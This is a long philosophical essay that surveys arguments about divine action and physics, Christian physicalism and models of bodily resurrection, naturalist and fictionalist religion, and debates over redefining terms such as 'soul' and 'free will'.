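If God chooses every quantum outcome, God chooses the ones that give children leukaemia. Russell suggests that God determined all quantum events until conscious animals evolved, and has since increasingly refrained from determining those in their brains that underlie choices. Plantinga suggests that immaterial human souls cause some of the collapses in their own brains. On either view, people rather than God would be responsible for murders. But neither would relieve God of responsibility for leukaemia, or for the hundreds of millions of years of animal suffering that no creature chose.

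Russell admits that his proposal leaves the problem of evil "stunningly exacerbated". He looks for an answer in the Christian hope of resurrection and a new creation. *Does God act in the quantum world?* concludes that the problem is still open.

If God can't break the Born rule, harmful mutations must occur at about the predicted rate, and God can't prevent many of them. This partly excuses God for allowing them, but only to the extent that the rule also keeps God from doing much good. God would still choose which children fall ill, and an all-powerful God could presumably have made a world with a different rule.

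Tracy's *Special Divine Action and Natural Science* (2015) defends the general idea that God might determine what nature leaves open. Tracy prefers to say that God may settle only some quantum events and leave the rest to chance. On this version, God permits most harmful mutations instead of choosing them. Many people see a moral difference between permitting harm and causing it, but the difference is small if preventing the harm would have been easy.

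Plantinga answers that God may have good reasons for acting in some cases and not in others, and that we have no reason to expect to know them. Oord, in *Plantinga, Divine Action, and Free Will*, finds this appeal to mystery disappointing. Plantinga's answer does show that our failure to think of a reason is only weak evidence that there is none, but it doesn't suggest what the reason might be, and Ellis thinks it would have to be "cast-iron".

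### Chaos as an opening

Polkinghorne hoped to find room for God in chaotic systems instead. Arthur Peacocke, a biochemist and Anglican priest, illustrated how sensitive such systems can be to small changes with an ideal game of billiards in which the balls lose almost no energy. If the average distance between balls is ten times their radius, an error in the 1,000th decimal place of the initial angle makes the game unpredictable after 1,000 collisions, so an adjustment that small could change the whole game.

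But the equations of chaos theory are deterministic, so God would have to change something that the laws had already settled. Polkinghorne replied that these equations only approximate a more flexible reality, and he took the unpredictability of chaotic systems as a sign that their future really is open. On this view, God could influence which course a system takes by supplying "active information", without adding energy.

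Chaotic systems would be just as unpredictable if the equations were exactly true, so their unpredictability is no evidence that the equations are approximate. The equations are also our reason for thinking that the 1,000th decimal place matters, and if they are only approximate, we have little reason to trust them at that level of detail. Saunders adds that active information relies on an infinitely fine structure that exists in the mathematics of chaos but cannot exist in the real world.

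If the later digits don't exist, as Potter and colleagues hold, there would be room for God to act, but chaos theory does not provide that room. Quantum events could also supply the initial nudges. Saunders thinks combining quantum mechanics with chaos would be the most promising version, although physicists have had great difficulty combining the two, and Koperski argues that chaotic systems are much less common than popular accounts suggest. Even if the combination worked, the room for God to act would come from quantum mechanics, and chaos would only make the effects larger.

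### Acting on the world as a whole

Peacocke thought that a God who steered individual quantum events would be intervening in secret. He also believed that even God could not know their outcomes in advance, to which Russell replies that God knows them because God decides them. Peacocke proposed instead that God influences the state of the whole universe, which then affects its parts from the top down, as emergentists think a mind affects a brain. He held that particular events could then happen because God intended them, without exceptions to the laws of physics, biology or psychology. The philosopher and theologian Philip Clayton likewise compares God's relation to the world with a mind's relation to its body.

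This proposal has the same main problem as downward causation. To change the whole, God has to make some particles do what they would not otherwise have done, which breaks a law unless the laws left their behaviour open. Tracy therefore argues that top-down influence needs gaps at the lower levels, which brings us back to quantum mechanics. Koperski adds that Kim's exclusion argument threatens any theory in which higher levels have causal powers of their own.

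The comparison with minds also does little to explain how God could act in the world. A membrane guides an ion through forces between particles, but a God who is not made of particles would need some other means.

### Plantinga on what the laws say

Plantinga thinks the search for gaps was unnecessary, because even Newton's physics leaves God free to act. Textbooks state the conservation of energy for isolated systems, meaning systems that nothing outside affects. If God created a full-grown horse in Times Square, the system containing the horse would not be isolated, so the law would not apply and God would not have broken it. Plantinga reads every law of nature as beginning with "When the universe is causally closed". Physicists don't assert that the universe is closed, and he regards the claim that it is as a philosophical addition.

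This argument has the same logic as Goff's defence of free will and is equally sound. It shows that miracles don't contradict the laws of physics, but it shows the same for any other outside influence, including ghosts that push furniture. Predictions that assume a closed system would tend to fail if something outside disturbed the system, yet they succeed repeatedly. This is evidence against frequent, large and irregular acts of God, though not against rare or well-hidden ones.

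Plantinga's account of laws also conflicts with his suggestion that God causes every collapse. If God did, the universe would never be causally closed, so laws that described only a closed universe would never apply to it. Plantinga recognizes this and says instead that laws describe the world when God is not treating it "in a special way". He admits that it is hard to say what counts as special.

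### Intervention under another name

Some theologians think that Russell has only given intervention a politer name. Christopher Knight complains that God still interferes, but now uses the laws of nature as tools instead of setting them aside. Plantinga goes further and argues that, in a quantum world, nobody can say what intervention is. He tries several definitions:

- **God causes something that would not otherwise have happened.** This is too broad, because most theists believe that God keeps everything in existence, and nobody calls that intervention.
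- **God does so by an act that goes beyond creating and sustaining the world.** Every special act of God is then an intervention by definition, and the search for a non-interventionist one is hopeless.
- **God causes an event that the earlier state of the world and the laws did not guarantee.** This works in a deterministic world, but in a quantum world they guarantee hardly anything.

Russell might do better to define intervention as God causing an event that the laws rule out, or making the frequencies of events depart from the Born rule. Russell's God does neither, so "non-interventionist" is a meaningful description of his view in this sense, and he states his own definition openly. The term would mislead only readers who took it to mean that every event has a complete natural explanation, because his view requires that some events lack one.

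Koperski agrees with Russell that God should not violate the laws of nature, but he wants a model that would survive if physicists returned to determinism. He thinks of laws as expressions of God's will for nature, and of determinism as a mathematical property of the equations, which allow only one continuation from a given starting state. If God changes the state, the same equations apply to the new one, much as they do when a player nudges a billiard ball, so no law is broken.

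This gives God far more freedom than Russell's model does, and it doesn't depend on an interpretation of quantum mechanics. But the change of state has no sufficient physical cause, and nothing in the previous state allowed for it. Most members of the Divine Action Project would call that an intervention. On Koperski's account, as on Plantinga's, God could part a sea without violating any law, so we learn very little about how much God interferes from knowing that no law is broken.

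### Compatibility without evidence

If any of these models succeeds, it shows that physics doesn't exclude divine action, but it provides no evidence that God acts. Russell himself holds that science can't detect God's choices even in principle, because a quantum event has no further natural cause for scientists to discover. He says the reasons for believing in these choices come from Scripture, reason and experience. Plantinga likewise says that belief in special divine action has its own source of support and does not depend on quantum mechanics.

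Harper (2015) calls non-interventionist views "epistemic deism" because, as far as we can tell, the world looks the same as it would if God had left it alone. The name is a little harsh, since Russell's God does affect what happens. A cluster of recoveries that broke the Born rule whenever people prayed would be evidence that something unusual was going on, but Russell's model rules out such a pattern. Someone who already believes that God healed a patient can use the model to answer the objection that physics makes this impossible. But the recovery itself is no reason to start believing it, since under the model the patient's odds are the same as in a world in which God did nothing.

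## Souls, resurrection and God under physicalism

Christian physicalists apply physicalism only to human beings, because even a God who acts without breaking any law of nature is not a physical thing. In *How to Live Forever Without Saving Your Soul*, Trenton Merricks uses "physicalism" to mean that human persons are physical, not that everything is. Baker (2017), in *A Materialist Model of Christian Resurrection*, also rejects souls but describes God as wholly immaterial. Murphy says that a purely physical creation can have a non-physical creator, in answer to some listeners at her lectures who assume that anyone who denies the soul must also deny God.

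### One mind without a brain

Murphy's position is consistent, but an argument against souls may also be an argument against God. Voelker (2011), in *Materialist Spirituality?*, observes that Christians who reject human souls still believe in one immaterial mind, God's. Philip Clayton, who thinks that human minds emerge from brains, admits that his belief in God contains an "ineliminable element of dualism". Schouten (2001), in *Theism, Dualism, and the Scientific Image of Humanity*, discusses a similar worry raised by Charles Taliaferro. People have traditionally understood God's relation to the world by analogy with a non-physical mind that directs a body, so if such a mind could not move a body, it is hard to see how a non-physical God could act on the world.

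How serious this is for a Christian physicalist depends on why she rejects souls. Voelker cites studies showing that after surgeons disconnected the two halves of patients' brains, each half could perceive things and decide on movements independently. This is evidence that human mental life depends on the brain, but it has little bearing on a being who never had one. Voelker also argues that a non-physical mind could not affect the body without violating causal closure and the conservation of energy. If that argument works, it applies to God too.

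Murphy relies mainly on evidence about brains. She treats physicalism as the core of a scientific research programme, which gains support as neuroscientists explain more of what people once attributed to the soul. She grants that such evidence could never refute dualism, because a dualist can always say that the soul's activity matches the brain's. Murphy's reason for giving up the soul is consistent with belief in God, whereas the argument that nothing non-physical could affect matter also rules out a God who creates matter or acts on it.

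### Experiencing God without a soul

Many Christians have thought of the soul as the part of a person that can relate to God. Murphy argues that people need no special faculty for this. In her view, ordinary thought and emotion are enough for six kinds of religious experience listed by the philosopher Caroline Franks Davis, which range from finding new hope in prayer to the mystic's sense of being one with everything.

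In Murphy's view, an experience is religious mostly because of its circumstances. A sick woman who sees her illness as a share in Christ's suffering feels ill in the ordinary way, but her beliefs may also give her joy. A vision of Christ may involve the same brain processes as a dream or a hallucination. It is genuine if Christ caused it, but not if a drug or wishful thinking did. Drugs can also produce experiences that feel like mystical ones. Murphy distinguishes the two by looking at the person's life, because a true mystical experience usually comes at the high point of a long spiritual search.

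This again uses Murphy's revised notion of supervenience. The circumstances that gave the lamp in her window its meaning were all physical, but here one of the circumstances is that God acted. Two people could therefore have identical brains and physical surroundings even though only one of them had met God. This view is compatible with physicalism about human beings but not with physicalism about everything. Murphy accepts that without an account of divine action, religious experience would reduce to biology, psychology and social life.

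Murphy also describes how believers can recognise God's action. Ignatius of Loyola, who founded the Jesuits, held that a person does nothing to bring on true consolation, and she adds that its good effects often last. These signs are weak evidence of God's action, because brains produce unexpected moods without divine help, and a mistaken belief that God has spoken could also change someone's life. Murphy does explain well how a person without a soul could experience God, if God exists.

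### Why a perfect copy may not be enough

Most Christians, and many Jews and Muslims, expect to live again after death. If a woman is wholly physical, it is hard to see what God could raise once her body has burned or rotted. God could presumably make a perfect copy of her, with all her memories. But God could have made the same copy while she was still alive, and then it would plainly have been somebody else. God could also make two copies. They couldn't both be her, since they would be two different people, and neither would have a better claim to be her than the other.

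Van Inwagen, who defended the consequence argument, is also a Christian who believes that people are wholly physical. In *The possibility of resurrection* (1978), he imagines monks who claim to own a manuscript in St Augustine's handwriting. They say that it burned in 457 and that God recreated it a year later. Van Inwagen replies that even God couldn't do this. God could make a perfect duplicate, but Augustine's hand would never have touched it.

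Putting a person's original atoms back in their original arrangement would not be enough to bring that person back. Suppose a man of fifty has none of the atoms he had at ten. God could collect the old atoms and arrange them as they were then, and a boy would be standing next to the man. The man and the boy couldn't both be the person who was once ten.

Van Inwagen thinks that an organism, unlike perhaps a watch, cannot survive being taken apart and reassembled. It continues to exist only if its earlier states cause its later ones in the right way, without outside help in putting it back together, and cremation breaks that causal chain. Other philosophers, following Derek Parfit, think that a copy with our memories and character would give us everything worth wanting in survival, though the traditional hope is that the person who died, rather than a copy, will live again.

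### The preserved body

If van Inwagen is right, God can resurrect a cremated person only by saving at least part of the body from the fire. He suggested that God might remove each person's corpse at the moment of death and leave a "simulacrum", a replica that rots or burns. John Wilson notes in *Books and Culture* that van Inwagen admits this sounds preposterous but doubts that anyone is in a position to judge. Closer To Truth's *Van Inwagen's Christian Materialism and Resurrection of the Dead* describes another version, in which God preserves only a "bare kernel" of the person's matter.

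The main objection is that God would be deceiving everybody. Families would bury replicas, and pathologists would examine organs that had never belonged to anyone. In *Materialism and the Resurrection*, Hasker (2011) discusses later attempts to do without the replicas and wonders how people would treat the remains of the dead if they believed van Inwagen's story. A defender can say that God never told anyone what was in the coffin. Preserving only a kernel would involve less deception, but then a small piece of tissue would have to be enough to make the raised body the dead person's.

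Van Inwagen meant the story to show only that resurrection is possible. According to Hasker, van Inwagen later withdrew the claim that this was the only way God could do it, and said there might be ways that he lacked the concepts to imagine. That position is reasonable for a believer, but it no longer explains how resurrection could happen. Van Inwagen also generally doubts that people can tell what is possible in situations far from everyday life, and it is unclear why his own story should be an exception.

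### The falling elevator

Dean Zimmerman, who has himself defended dualism, tried to help materialists do without the replicas. He named his model after cartoon characters who survive in a falling elevator by jumping out just before it hits the ground. In *The Compatibility of Materialism and Survival* (1999), his proposal works roughly as follows:

1. Just before a woman dies, God gives every particle in her body the power to produce two successors, one here and one in the next world.
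2. The particles here form a corpse. It is a real corpse, made of the matter of her body.
3. The particles in the next world form a living body.
4. That body is hers, because her body just before death caused it directly, much as her body at any moment causes her body a moment later.

This view runs into trouble if doctors revive the body left behind. There would then be two living bodies, each with the same causal link to the woman before the split, and they couldn't both be her. A defender can say that she survives in the next world only if the body here is dead. But then whether the woman in heaven is the one who fell ill depends on what happens to a separate body in a hospital, which is strange.

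Loose (2012) concludes in *Constitution and the Falling Elevator* that the model leads either to a fatal problem about identity or to absurdity. Hasker examines replies by Zimmerman and, for a slightly different version of the model, by Timothy O'Connor and Jonathan Jacobs. He finds them at best partly successful and calls the model's prospects "not bright".

Another objection is that an organism's existing parts normally take in new matter a little at a time, whereas the body in the next world would be entirely new at once. Baber (2024), in *Personal Persistence and Post-Mortem Survival*, points out that the model assumes endurantism, the view that a person is wholly present at every moment of her life. On the rival view, a person is spread out in time, as a film is over its frames, and the problem of two successors takes a different form.

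Igor Gasparov makes a more theological criticism in *The "Falling Elevator" and Resurrection from the Dead* (2021). Christians believe that people die and that God then raises them, but in Zimmerman's model the woman escapes death by jumping out just in time. Gasparov's criticism seems right, and it may be the worst problem for a Christian, because even a model that avoids every puzzle about identity would not describe a resurrection if nobody in it had died.

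Taliaferro and Knuths (2017), in *Thought Experiments in Philosophy of Religion*, prefer thought experiments that stay close to actual experience and to the values at stake, and they find that van Inwagen's and Zimmerman's stories fall short of that standard. Their criticism is fair if the stories are meant to express what believers hope for, but weaker if they are meant only to show that resurrection is possible, since an all-powerful God could do very odd things.

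### Baker's constitution view

On Baker's view, a body makes up a person without being identical to her, as a block of marble makes up a statue. The marble is not identical to the statue, because it existed first, yet the statue contains no extra, immaterial ingredient. Baker holds that a first-person perspective, the ability to think of herself *as* herself, is essential to a person. She must always have a body, but not any particular one.

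On Baker's view, God could miraculously give the dead woman a new, imperishable body, and she would be the same person as long as she had the same first-person perspective. The view therefore doesn't require stolen corpses or splitting particles. It also fits St Paul's teaching that the dead will rise with a different kind of body.

It is hard to say what makes a first-person perspective the same one over time. If God made two people with a dead woman's memories, each would think "I remember my wedding", and at most one of them could be right. Baker holds that there would be a fact about which of them, if either, was the dead woman, but she doesn't explain what that fact consists in, except that the perspective would be the same person's. Loose therefore objects that she fails to explain identity over time.

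Merricks would reply that nothing informative explains personal identity over time in ordinary life either, so believers needn't explain it in the case of resurrection. Dualists are not obviously better off, since they struggle to say what makes a soul the same soul from one day to the next. They can at least say that the soul never stopped existing, whereas Baker's person may have to come back after a gap. Her view is also hard to reconcile with physicalism. If the two new people were physically alike and had the same physical connection to the dead woman, no physical fact would determine which of them was her. Facts about who is who would then not supervene on physical facts, even for human beings.

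### Scripture and the time before the resurrection

Goetz and Taliaferro, in *The Prospect of Christian Materialism*, start from the fact that the Christian tradition has been firmly dualist for two thousand years. Most Christians have believed that the soul exists, survives death and receives a body again at the final resurrection. The Catholic Catechism, which Voelker quotes, teaches that God creates each soul directly and that it does not perish when it leaves the body.

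In her Metanexus lecture, Murphy argues that Christians have misread their own scriptures. In 1911 the biblical scholar H. Wheeler Robinson argued that the Hebrew Bible's writers saw a human being as a single thing, and that later translators had read Greek ideas about the soul into the text. By mid-century many scholars were saying the same about the New Testament. Murphy traces Christian dualism to the second century, when the *Epistle to Diognetus* described people as having an immortal soul. She adds that Neil Gillman has defended a physicalist reading of Judaism. The Muslim scholars she met in Iran all believed in something beyond the body, although she finds precedents for physicalism in the history of Islam.

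Dualist theologians such as John Cooper argue that the New Testament describes people who are with God before the resurrection. On the cross, Jesus tells the thief beside him that they will be together in paradise that day. Paul writes of being away from the body and at home with the Lord. The Book of Revelation describes the souls of martyrs crying out for justice while history continues. If the dead are conscious between death and resurrection, while their bodies are in the ground, it seems that people can exist without their bodies.

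A physicalist has several ways to reply, all with a cost:

- **The dead do not exist until the last day.** They would notice no delay, just as a patient under anaesthetic doesn't, but nobody would be with God in the meantime.
- **God stores the dead, as in van Inwagen's story.** They would exist, but a stored corpse is not conscious.
- **The dead receive new bodies at once.** They would be conscious, but it is then unclear what is left to happen to them at the general resurrection.

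The first two replies also make it hard to see why Catholics and Orthodox Christians should ask dead saints to pray for them.

Birkett (2006), in *Conscious Objections*, thinks the Bible doesn't settle whether people have immaterial souls. She says the words translated as "soul" most literally mean breath or life, and in context refer to the person. She concludes that a physical explanation of consciousness would not refute Christianity. She is probably right about the words, but the dualists' best evidence is what the texts describe the dead as doing. Dualists, however, have some trouble explaining why the resurrection of the body matters so much if people can be happy with God without it. Physicalism fits this central doctrine well, but it is hard to reconcile with the texts' descriptions of the dead before the resurrection.

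### Religion without divine action

The philosopher of religion Willem Drees applies physicalism to everything that people know of or interact with. According to Griffin's *A Richer or a Poorer Naturalism?* (1997), Drees holds that God never influences the world, not even through human experience. That excludes providence, miracles and answers to prayer. Griffin says that Drees also has to give up life after death because he identifies people with their brains. That identification doesn't rule out life after death by itself, since van Inwagen thinks people are wholly physical and still expects a resurrection. But Drees's denial of divine action does rule out a resurrection brought about by God.

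Drees uses the word "God" for the ground of the world. He thinks science can't explain why anything exists, and he offers his ideas about God as speculations and ideals to live by, not as claims of fact. He values Christianity because it is "useful and powerful". He also concedes that if God played no part in causing people's ideas about gods, those ideas are extremely unlikely to be accurate. His view therefore leaves no room for revelation, though someone could still infer a ground of the world by argument.

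Griffin thinks Drees has given up more than science requires. Like Drees, he rejects supernatural interruptions of natural processes, but he follows the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who held that the basic things in nature have some form of experience and that God influences all of them. God never has to interrupt the course of events, because divine influence is always part of it. On this view, people can pray to God and can perceive God without using their senses.

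One of Griffin's arguments appeals to what he calls hard-core common sense, the beliefs that people can't help presupposing in practice, even if they deny them in theory. These include the belief in a world outside our minds and, according to Griffin, the belief in freedom. He argues that a theory is inadequate if it can't accommodate them. His argument is a good reason to distrust a theory on which people never act for reasons, but it doesn't show that freedom requires anything beyond physics, because someone deciding what to order may need to assume only that her decision will make a difference.

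Drees suggests that people do advanced mathematics, which hunter-gatherers had no use for, with abilities that evolved for other purposes. Griffin also objects to this explanation, calling it a dodge that would make Darwinism impossible to refute. But some abilities clearly are by-products. Children learn to read, for example, even though people invented writing too recently for the brain to have evolved for it. Griffin's appeal to parapsychology is weaker still. He argues that evidence of telepathy would show that people can perceive without their senses, but parapsychologists have not produced results that other researchers can reliably repeat.

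Griffin's naturalism keeps more of traditional religion than Drees's does because Griffin gives up more of physicalism. If God's influence changes what particles do, Griffin's account raises the same questions about the Born rule as other accounts of divine action.

### God as nature, and religion as fiction

In the seventeenth century, Baruch Spinoza identified God with nature. Schouten discusses a modern relative of this idea, in which the mind of God is the set of the most basic laws of physics, and complains that such a God is impersonal and distant. Physicalism has room for nature and its laws, but laws can't love, forgive or hear prayers, so this view preserves mainly the awe found in traditional religion.

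Schouten has more sympathy for Gordon Kaufman and Sallie McFague, theologians who want to replace the picture of God as a king or father outside the world with one in which God and the evolving world are closely united. He cites the ancient Greek poet Xenophanes, who said that if horses could draw, they would draw gods that looked like horses. Schouten thinks we have no good reason to attribute human qualities to God, let alone an immaterial mind that humans only thought they had. This is a reasonable caution against inferring God's nature from our own, but it doesn't show that God has no mind, because people can reach a true belief from a false analogy.

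Religious fictionalists keep the usual meaning of "God". A fictionalist joins in hymns, prayers and creeds much as a theatregoer enters into a play, without believing that the story is true. She can let the story shape her life and still accept physicalism, because she doesn't assert anything that contradicts it. But some of what religion offers seems to depend on belief. For example, a dying man will probably take less comfort in heaven if he thinks it is fictional.

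Voelker would keep some religious practices without the beliefs behind them. He points out that religious traditions developed techniques for exploring and transforming consciousness, and that these may work for people who reject the traditions' dualism. Meditation can calm someone whether or not she will be reborn, but a prayer for help needs someone to hear it.

| View | Creation | Providence and prayer | Afterlife | Worship |
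|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian physicalism | Kept | Kept, if God can act in the world | Kept, as bodily resurrection | Kept |
| Griffin's naturalism | God shapes the world but does not make it from nothing | God influences events but never overrides them | Left open | Kept |
| Drees's naturalism | Only a speculation about why anything exists | Dropped | Dropped | Kept as part of a useful tradition |
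| God as nature | Nature has no separate creator | Dropped | No personal survival | Awe at nature |
| Fictionalism | True only in the story | True only in the story | True only in the story | Kept as a practice |

### Defining the supernatural

Yudkowsky argues that religion inherently conflicts with reductionism. He uses the historian Richard Carrier's definition of a supernatural explanation as one that appeals to mental things that cannot be reduced to anything non-mental. If a spirit stepped out of a tree and begged people not to cut it down, but a microscope showed that she consisted of particles that followed ordinary laws, people would soon regard her as a surprising new kind of creature. Similarly, Yudkowsky would count a being who ran our universe from outside, but had a brain made of particles, as a scientific hypothesis rather than a god. Real gods and souls would have to be irreducibly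 mental, which reductionism rules out.

This definition suits the God of classical theism. Thomas Aquinas held that God has no parts, so God's mind can't consist of anything simpler. But Yudkowsky's readers found cases that the definition fits less well. A Latter-day Saint wrote that his church teaches that God has a body of flesh and bones, spirits are a kind of matter, and God breaks no natural laws. Another reader concluded that this God was a sufficiently advanced alien, and the Latter-day Saint more or less agreed. A third reader pointed out that Buddhists deny that the mind is a single irreducible thing. The definition is also too broad, since it makes panpsychism supernatural even if there are no gods.

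One reader preferred the dictionary's definition, that the supernatural is whatever natural law can't explain. Others asked whether this meant only the laws we know or all the laws there are. On the first reading, some quantum effects were supernatural until physicists understood them, and on the second, the supernatural may be unreal by definition. Carrier's definition avoids this problem and identifies what most theists and reductionists disagree about. It supports the conclusion that reductionism conflicts with any religion whose God is irreducibly mental, which is a slightly narrower conclusion than Yudkowsky's.

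Yudkowsky adds that if reductionism is true, people can't even imagine an irreducible mind in detail, because their brains are made of simple parts and can only build models out of simple parts. Several readers thought they could imagine one well enough. One described a world in which physics held everywhere except at a few points in the brain, where special laws of psychology took over. Another imagined a tree spirit who was the same white stuff at every magnification, but whose behaviour people could learn to predict by watching her.

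Yudkowsky's argument shows that evidence could never prove a mind irreducible, because some complicated arrangement of parts might always produce the same behaviour. The idea of an irreducible mind may still be coherent, though. Carroll and Parola's equation with an extra term for a large-scale variable describes a world with roughly this kind of irreducibility, and physicists could test for it.

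Yudkowsky does not want scientists to rule out religious claims in advance. He suggests replacing God with an imaginary alien who does the same things, working out what evidence we should then expect, and looking for it. For example, if someone parted the Red Sea and drowned an army, archaeologists might find remains, and he says they haven't. This is a sensible way to test claims about public events, but it can't test a God like Robert Russell's, whose choices leave no trace in the statistics.

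### Compatibilism about religious language

A more conciliatory essay on an internet forum extends compatibilism from free will to religious language. Its author recommends looking for things that play the same role in two worldviews, so that people who hold either one can use the same word for them. In one example, a missionary told villagers about bacteria but could not persuade them to boil their water. When she said that boiling would drive out evil spirits, they did it, and their babies stopped dying. The author regards this as translation rather than lying, since to the villagers an evil spirit is whatever makes people ill.

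Translating "spirits" as "bacteria" works as long as people only need to know whether to boil the water. It fails when the two theories lead people to act differently. Villagers who believe in spirits may try to drive them out with a ceremony instead of boiling the water, an idea they would not have got from the word "bacteria".

The author also suggests that people might one day call a superintelligent machine "God", because it would have some of the power that believers attribute to God, but acknowledges that many believers would find this offensive or idolatrous. Such a machine might answer requests and look after people, but it would not have created the universe, and most believers think that only the creator deserves worship.

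The most persuasive example is about the soul. The author, a materialist, used to tell their mother that souls don't exist, which ended the conversation. Now the author takes "soul" to mean a person's inner life, values and dignity, which both of them care about and can discuss without disagreeing. But if the mother asks whether her soul will survive her body's death, they will be arguing again.

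## Equivocation: when a redefined term keeps its subject

Someone who says that souls exist, but means only a person's inner life and dignity, may have corrected an old mistake about souls or may have changed the subject. The same doubt arises about free will that determinism allows, qualia that are brain states, and a God who is identical to nature. Redefining a word can be legitimate, as it often is in science.

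### Heat, phlogiston and whales

Scientists kept the concept of heat when they found that heat is molecular motion, but they dropped phlogiston, a substance that the chemist Georg Stahl thought things release when they burn. As Wacome points out, a scientist can in principle replace "The water in the beaker has a temperature of 100 degrees" with a very long statement about molecules, so chemistry textbooks can still refer to heat. Nobody can replace Stahl's statements about phlogiston in this way.

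After Antoine Lavoisier showed that burning things take in oxygen, chemists could have tried to save the word "phlogiston" by redefining "full of phlogiston" as "ready to combine with oxygen". Many of Stahl's sentences would then have come out true. But phlogiston was supposed to be a substance that leaves the wood, and there is no such substance. People were badly wrong about heat too, but scientists gave up only the caloric fluid and kept heat. This is most likely because people could point to hot stoves and boiling water long before they had a theory of heat, whereas "phlogiston" and "caloric" entered the language as names for things people believed in only because of a theory.

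Philosophers of language have two main accounts of what a word refers to. On the descriptive account, it refers to whatever fits the description people associate with it, and to nothing if nothing fits. On the causal-historical account, it refers to whatever people first attached it to, however wrong their beliefs about that thing were. Caruso (2015), in *Free will eliminativism*, compares whales with witches. People once thought whales were fish, and biologists kept the word and reclassified whales as mammals. People also had false beliefs about witches, but they concluded that witches didn't exist.

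In *Ambiguous Reference*, Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon argue that each account is right some of the time, because a word for a natural kind can take either reading, depending on the conversation. Nichols applies this to free will. He assumes that ordinary people wrongly believe their choices are undetermined. According to Caruso, he then argues that "Free will does not exist" is true, because people read such sentences descriptively, and that "Free will isn't what we thought" is also true, because it allows the causal-historical reading. If Nichols is right, Harris and Dennett could both be right.

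Caruso grants that reference is ambiguous, but still thinks we should conclude that there is no free will. He suggests that people first applied the term to their experience of acting freely, since they would hardly have come up with the idea if they had not felt in control of their actions. He thinks this experience presents our choices as undetermined, so if they are determined, the term refers to nothing on either account of reference. But an experience can lead people to name something and still misrepresent it. Stars look like small lights on the inside of a dome, but the word "star" has always referred to enormous distant suns. "Free will" might likewise refer to whatever produces the experience, such as the capacity to deliberate.

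A general theory of reference is unlikely to settle whether a redefined term keeps its subject. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) describes tests of how people use a biological kind term, rather than what they think it refers to. The results contained both descriptive and causal-historical elements, and the paper concludes that different terms probably work in different ways.

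### Changing the meaning openly

Manuel Vargas openly recommends changing the meaning of "free will". His view is a form of revisionism, which *A Companion to Free Will* (Campbell, Mickelson and White, 2023) describes as the view that the correct account of free will clashes with the ordinary notion or with practices such as blame and punishment. Vargas separates what people think about free will from what they ought to think. He accepts that ordinary thinking is partly libertarian, but proposes a concept that doesn't require undetermined choices.

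A revisionist isn't equivocating, because he announces the new meaning, but he still needs a reason to keep the old word. Vargas's reason is that the revised concept can serve the same purposes as the old one, chiefly justifying praise and blame. The revised concept can probably justify blame if blame only has to make people better at responding to moral reasons. But it may not be able to show that a murderer deserves to suffer, and keeping the word could hide that loss.

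### Banning the word

In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers proposes a test of whether two people disagree about anything except a word. He starts with William James's story of a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them. People who disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel have nothing left to argue about once someone distinguishes two meanings of "go round". The man does go round the squirrel if this means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then on its right, behind it and on its left.

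Many disputed words don't have two tidy definitions, so Chalmers suggests banning the word instead:

1. Forbid both sides to use the word, or any undisputed synonym.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about, as part of the original dispute.
3. If there is one, the dispute was about more than the word. If there isn't, it was probably verbal.

Two people who argue about whether Pluto is a planet may agree about its size, its orbit and everything else, but jurors who disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer will probably also disagree about whether he stabbed anyone.

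When two sides define a term differently, Chalmers gives each definition its own numbered word. Physicalism₁ might be the view that everything depends on the properties described by a finished physics, and physicalism₂ might add that none of those properties are mental. If two philosophers agree on whether each thesis is true, he finds it hard to see what they could still disagree about, except which thesis deserves the name or matters more. Much of the argument over whether panpsychists count as physicalists looks verbal by this test.

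The test has limits. Whether an act counts as torture may be a verbal question, but the answer can change how people treat those who did it. People may also lack other words for a real disagreement. If "good" were a language's only moral word, its speakers could still disagree about morality, but they couldn't state the disagreement without that word. Chalmers thinks that in English this happens only with very basic concepts.

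### Which freedom deserves the name

Balaguer (2012), in *Replies to McKenna, Pereboom, and Kane*, splits the question of whether people have free will into two questions, what "free will" means and which kinds of freedom people have. Suppose we already knew that people had freedoms A, B and C but lacked P, Q and R. If we then discovered that "free will" means C, we would learn that people have free will, but nothing substantial about how they make decisions.

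Michael McKenna objected that we can learn about the world by attending to our concepts. Balaguer agrees that listing possible kinds of freedom can lead to discoveries, but holds that if the ordinary concept of free will turned out to be libertarian, that would be no reason to think anyone makes libertarian choices. He is surely right. We likewise can't find out whether there are any witches from the meaning of "witch".

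Balaguer also makes a bolder claim about the accounts of free will that philosophers now discuss. When we ask whether one of these accounts is compatible with determinism, he says, the only controversial part is how to understand some word in it. The ability to do otherwise, for example, is compatible with determinism on a conditional analysis of "ability" and incompatible on a libertarian one. This claim seems too strong, because some of the work has been logic, including part of McKay and Johnson's refutation of rule beta, which was a proof. Balaguer says he would accept a real counterexample, since his main claim would survive.

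In *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, van Inwagen (2025) would also drop the phrase "free will", but he thinks one question about one ability remains. He says that in ordinary speech, Sally signs a contract of her own free will if nobody threatened her, and the phrase means almost nothing beyond that. Philosophers in the 1960s used it as an abbreviation for being able to do otherwise. Their successors mistook the abbreviation for a theory and kept trying to improve it, until different philosophers meant different things by it. Peped's *Van Inwagen’s Libertarianism* quotes an earlier remark by van Inwagen that "compatibilist free will" and "libertarian free will" are names for the same thing.

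He asks whether someone deciding between two courses of action in a deterministic world could have both the ability to take the first and the ability to take the second. He then asks whether anything is ever anyone's fault if people who deliberate always lack one of these abilities.

Balaguer would say that the first question splits again once someone asks what "able" means. Chalmers suggests that for van Inwagen, what a person could have done may be a bedrock concept, too basic to explain in other terms. If so, compatibilists and incompatibilists disagree about the same thing, even if they can't restate it. Philosophers' trouble analysing ability is some evidence for this, but we should also expect that trouble if people use "able" in several ways, as Menges's example of the physicist who might have become a lawyer suggests.

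### Surveys about determinism

Harris and Dennett make opposite claims about what most people mean by "free will", and experimental philosophers have tried to find out who is right. For *Surveying Freedom* (2005), Nahmias, Morris and colleagues gave undergraduates who had not studied the subject a story about a supercomputer. In 2150, twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, the computer deduces from the laws of nature and the state of the world that he will rob a bank at 6 p.m. on 26 January 2195, and he does. In other versions he saves a child from a fire or goes jogging.

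| Question | Robbing the bank | Saving the child | Jogging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did he act of his own free will? | 76% yes | 68% yes | 79% yes |
| Does he deserve blame or praise? | 83% yes | 88% yes | Not asked |
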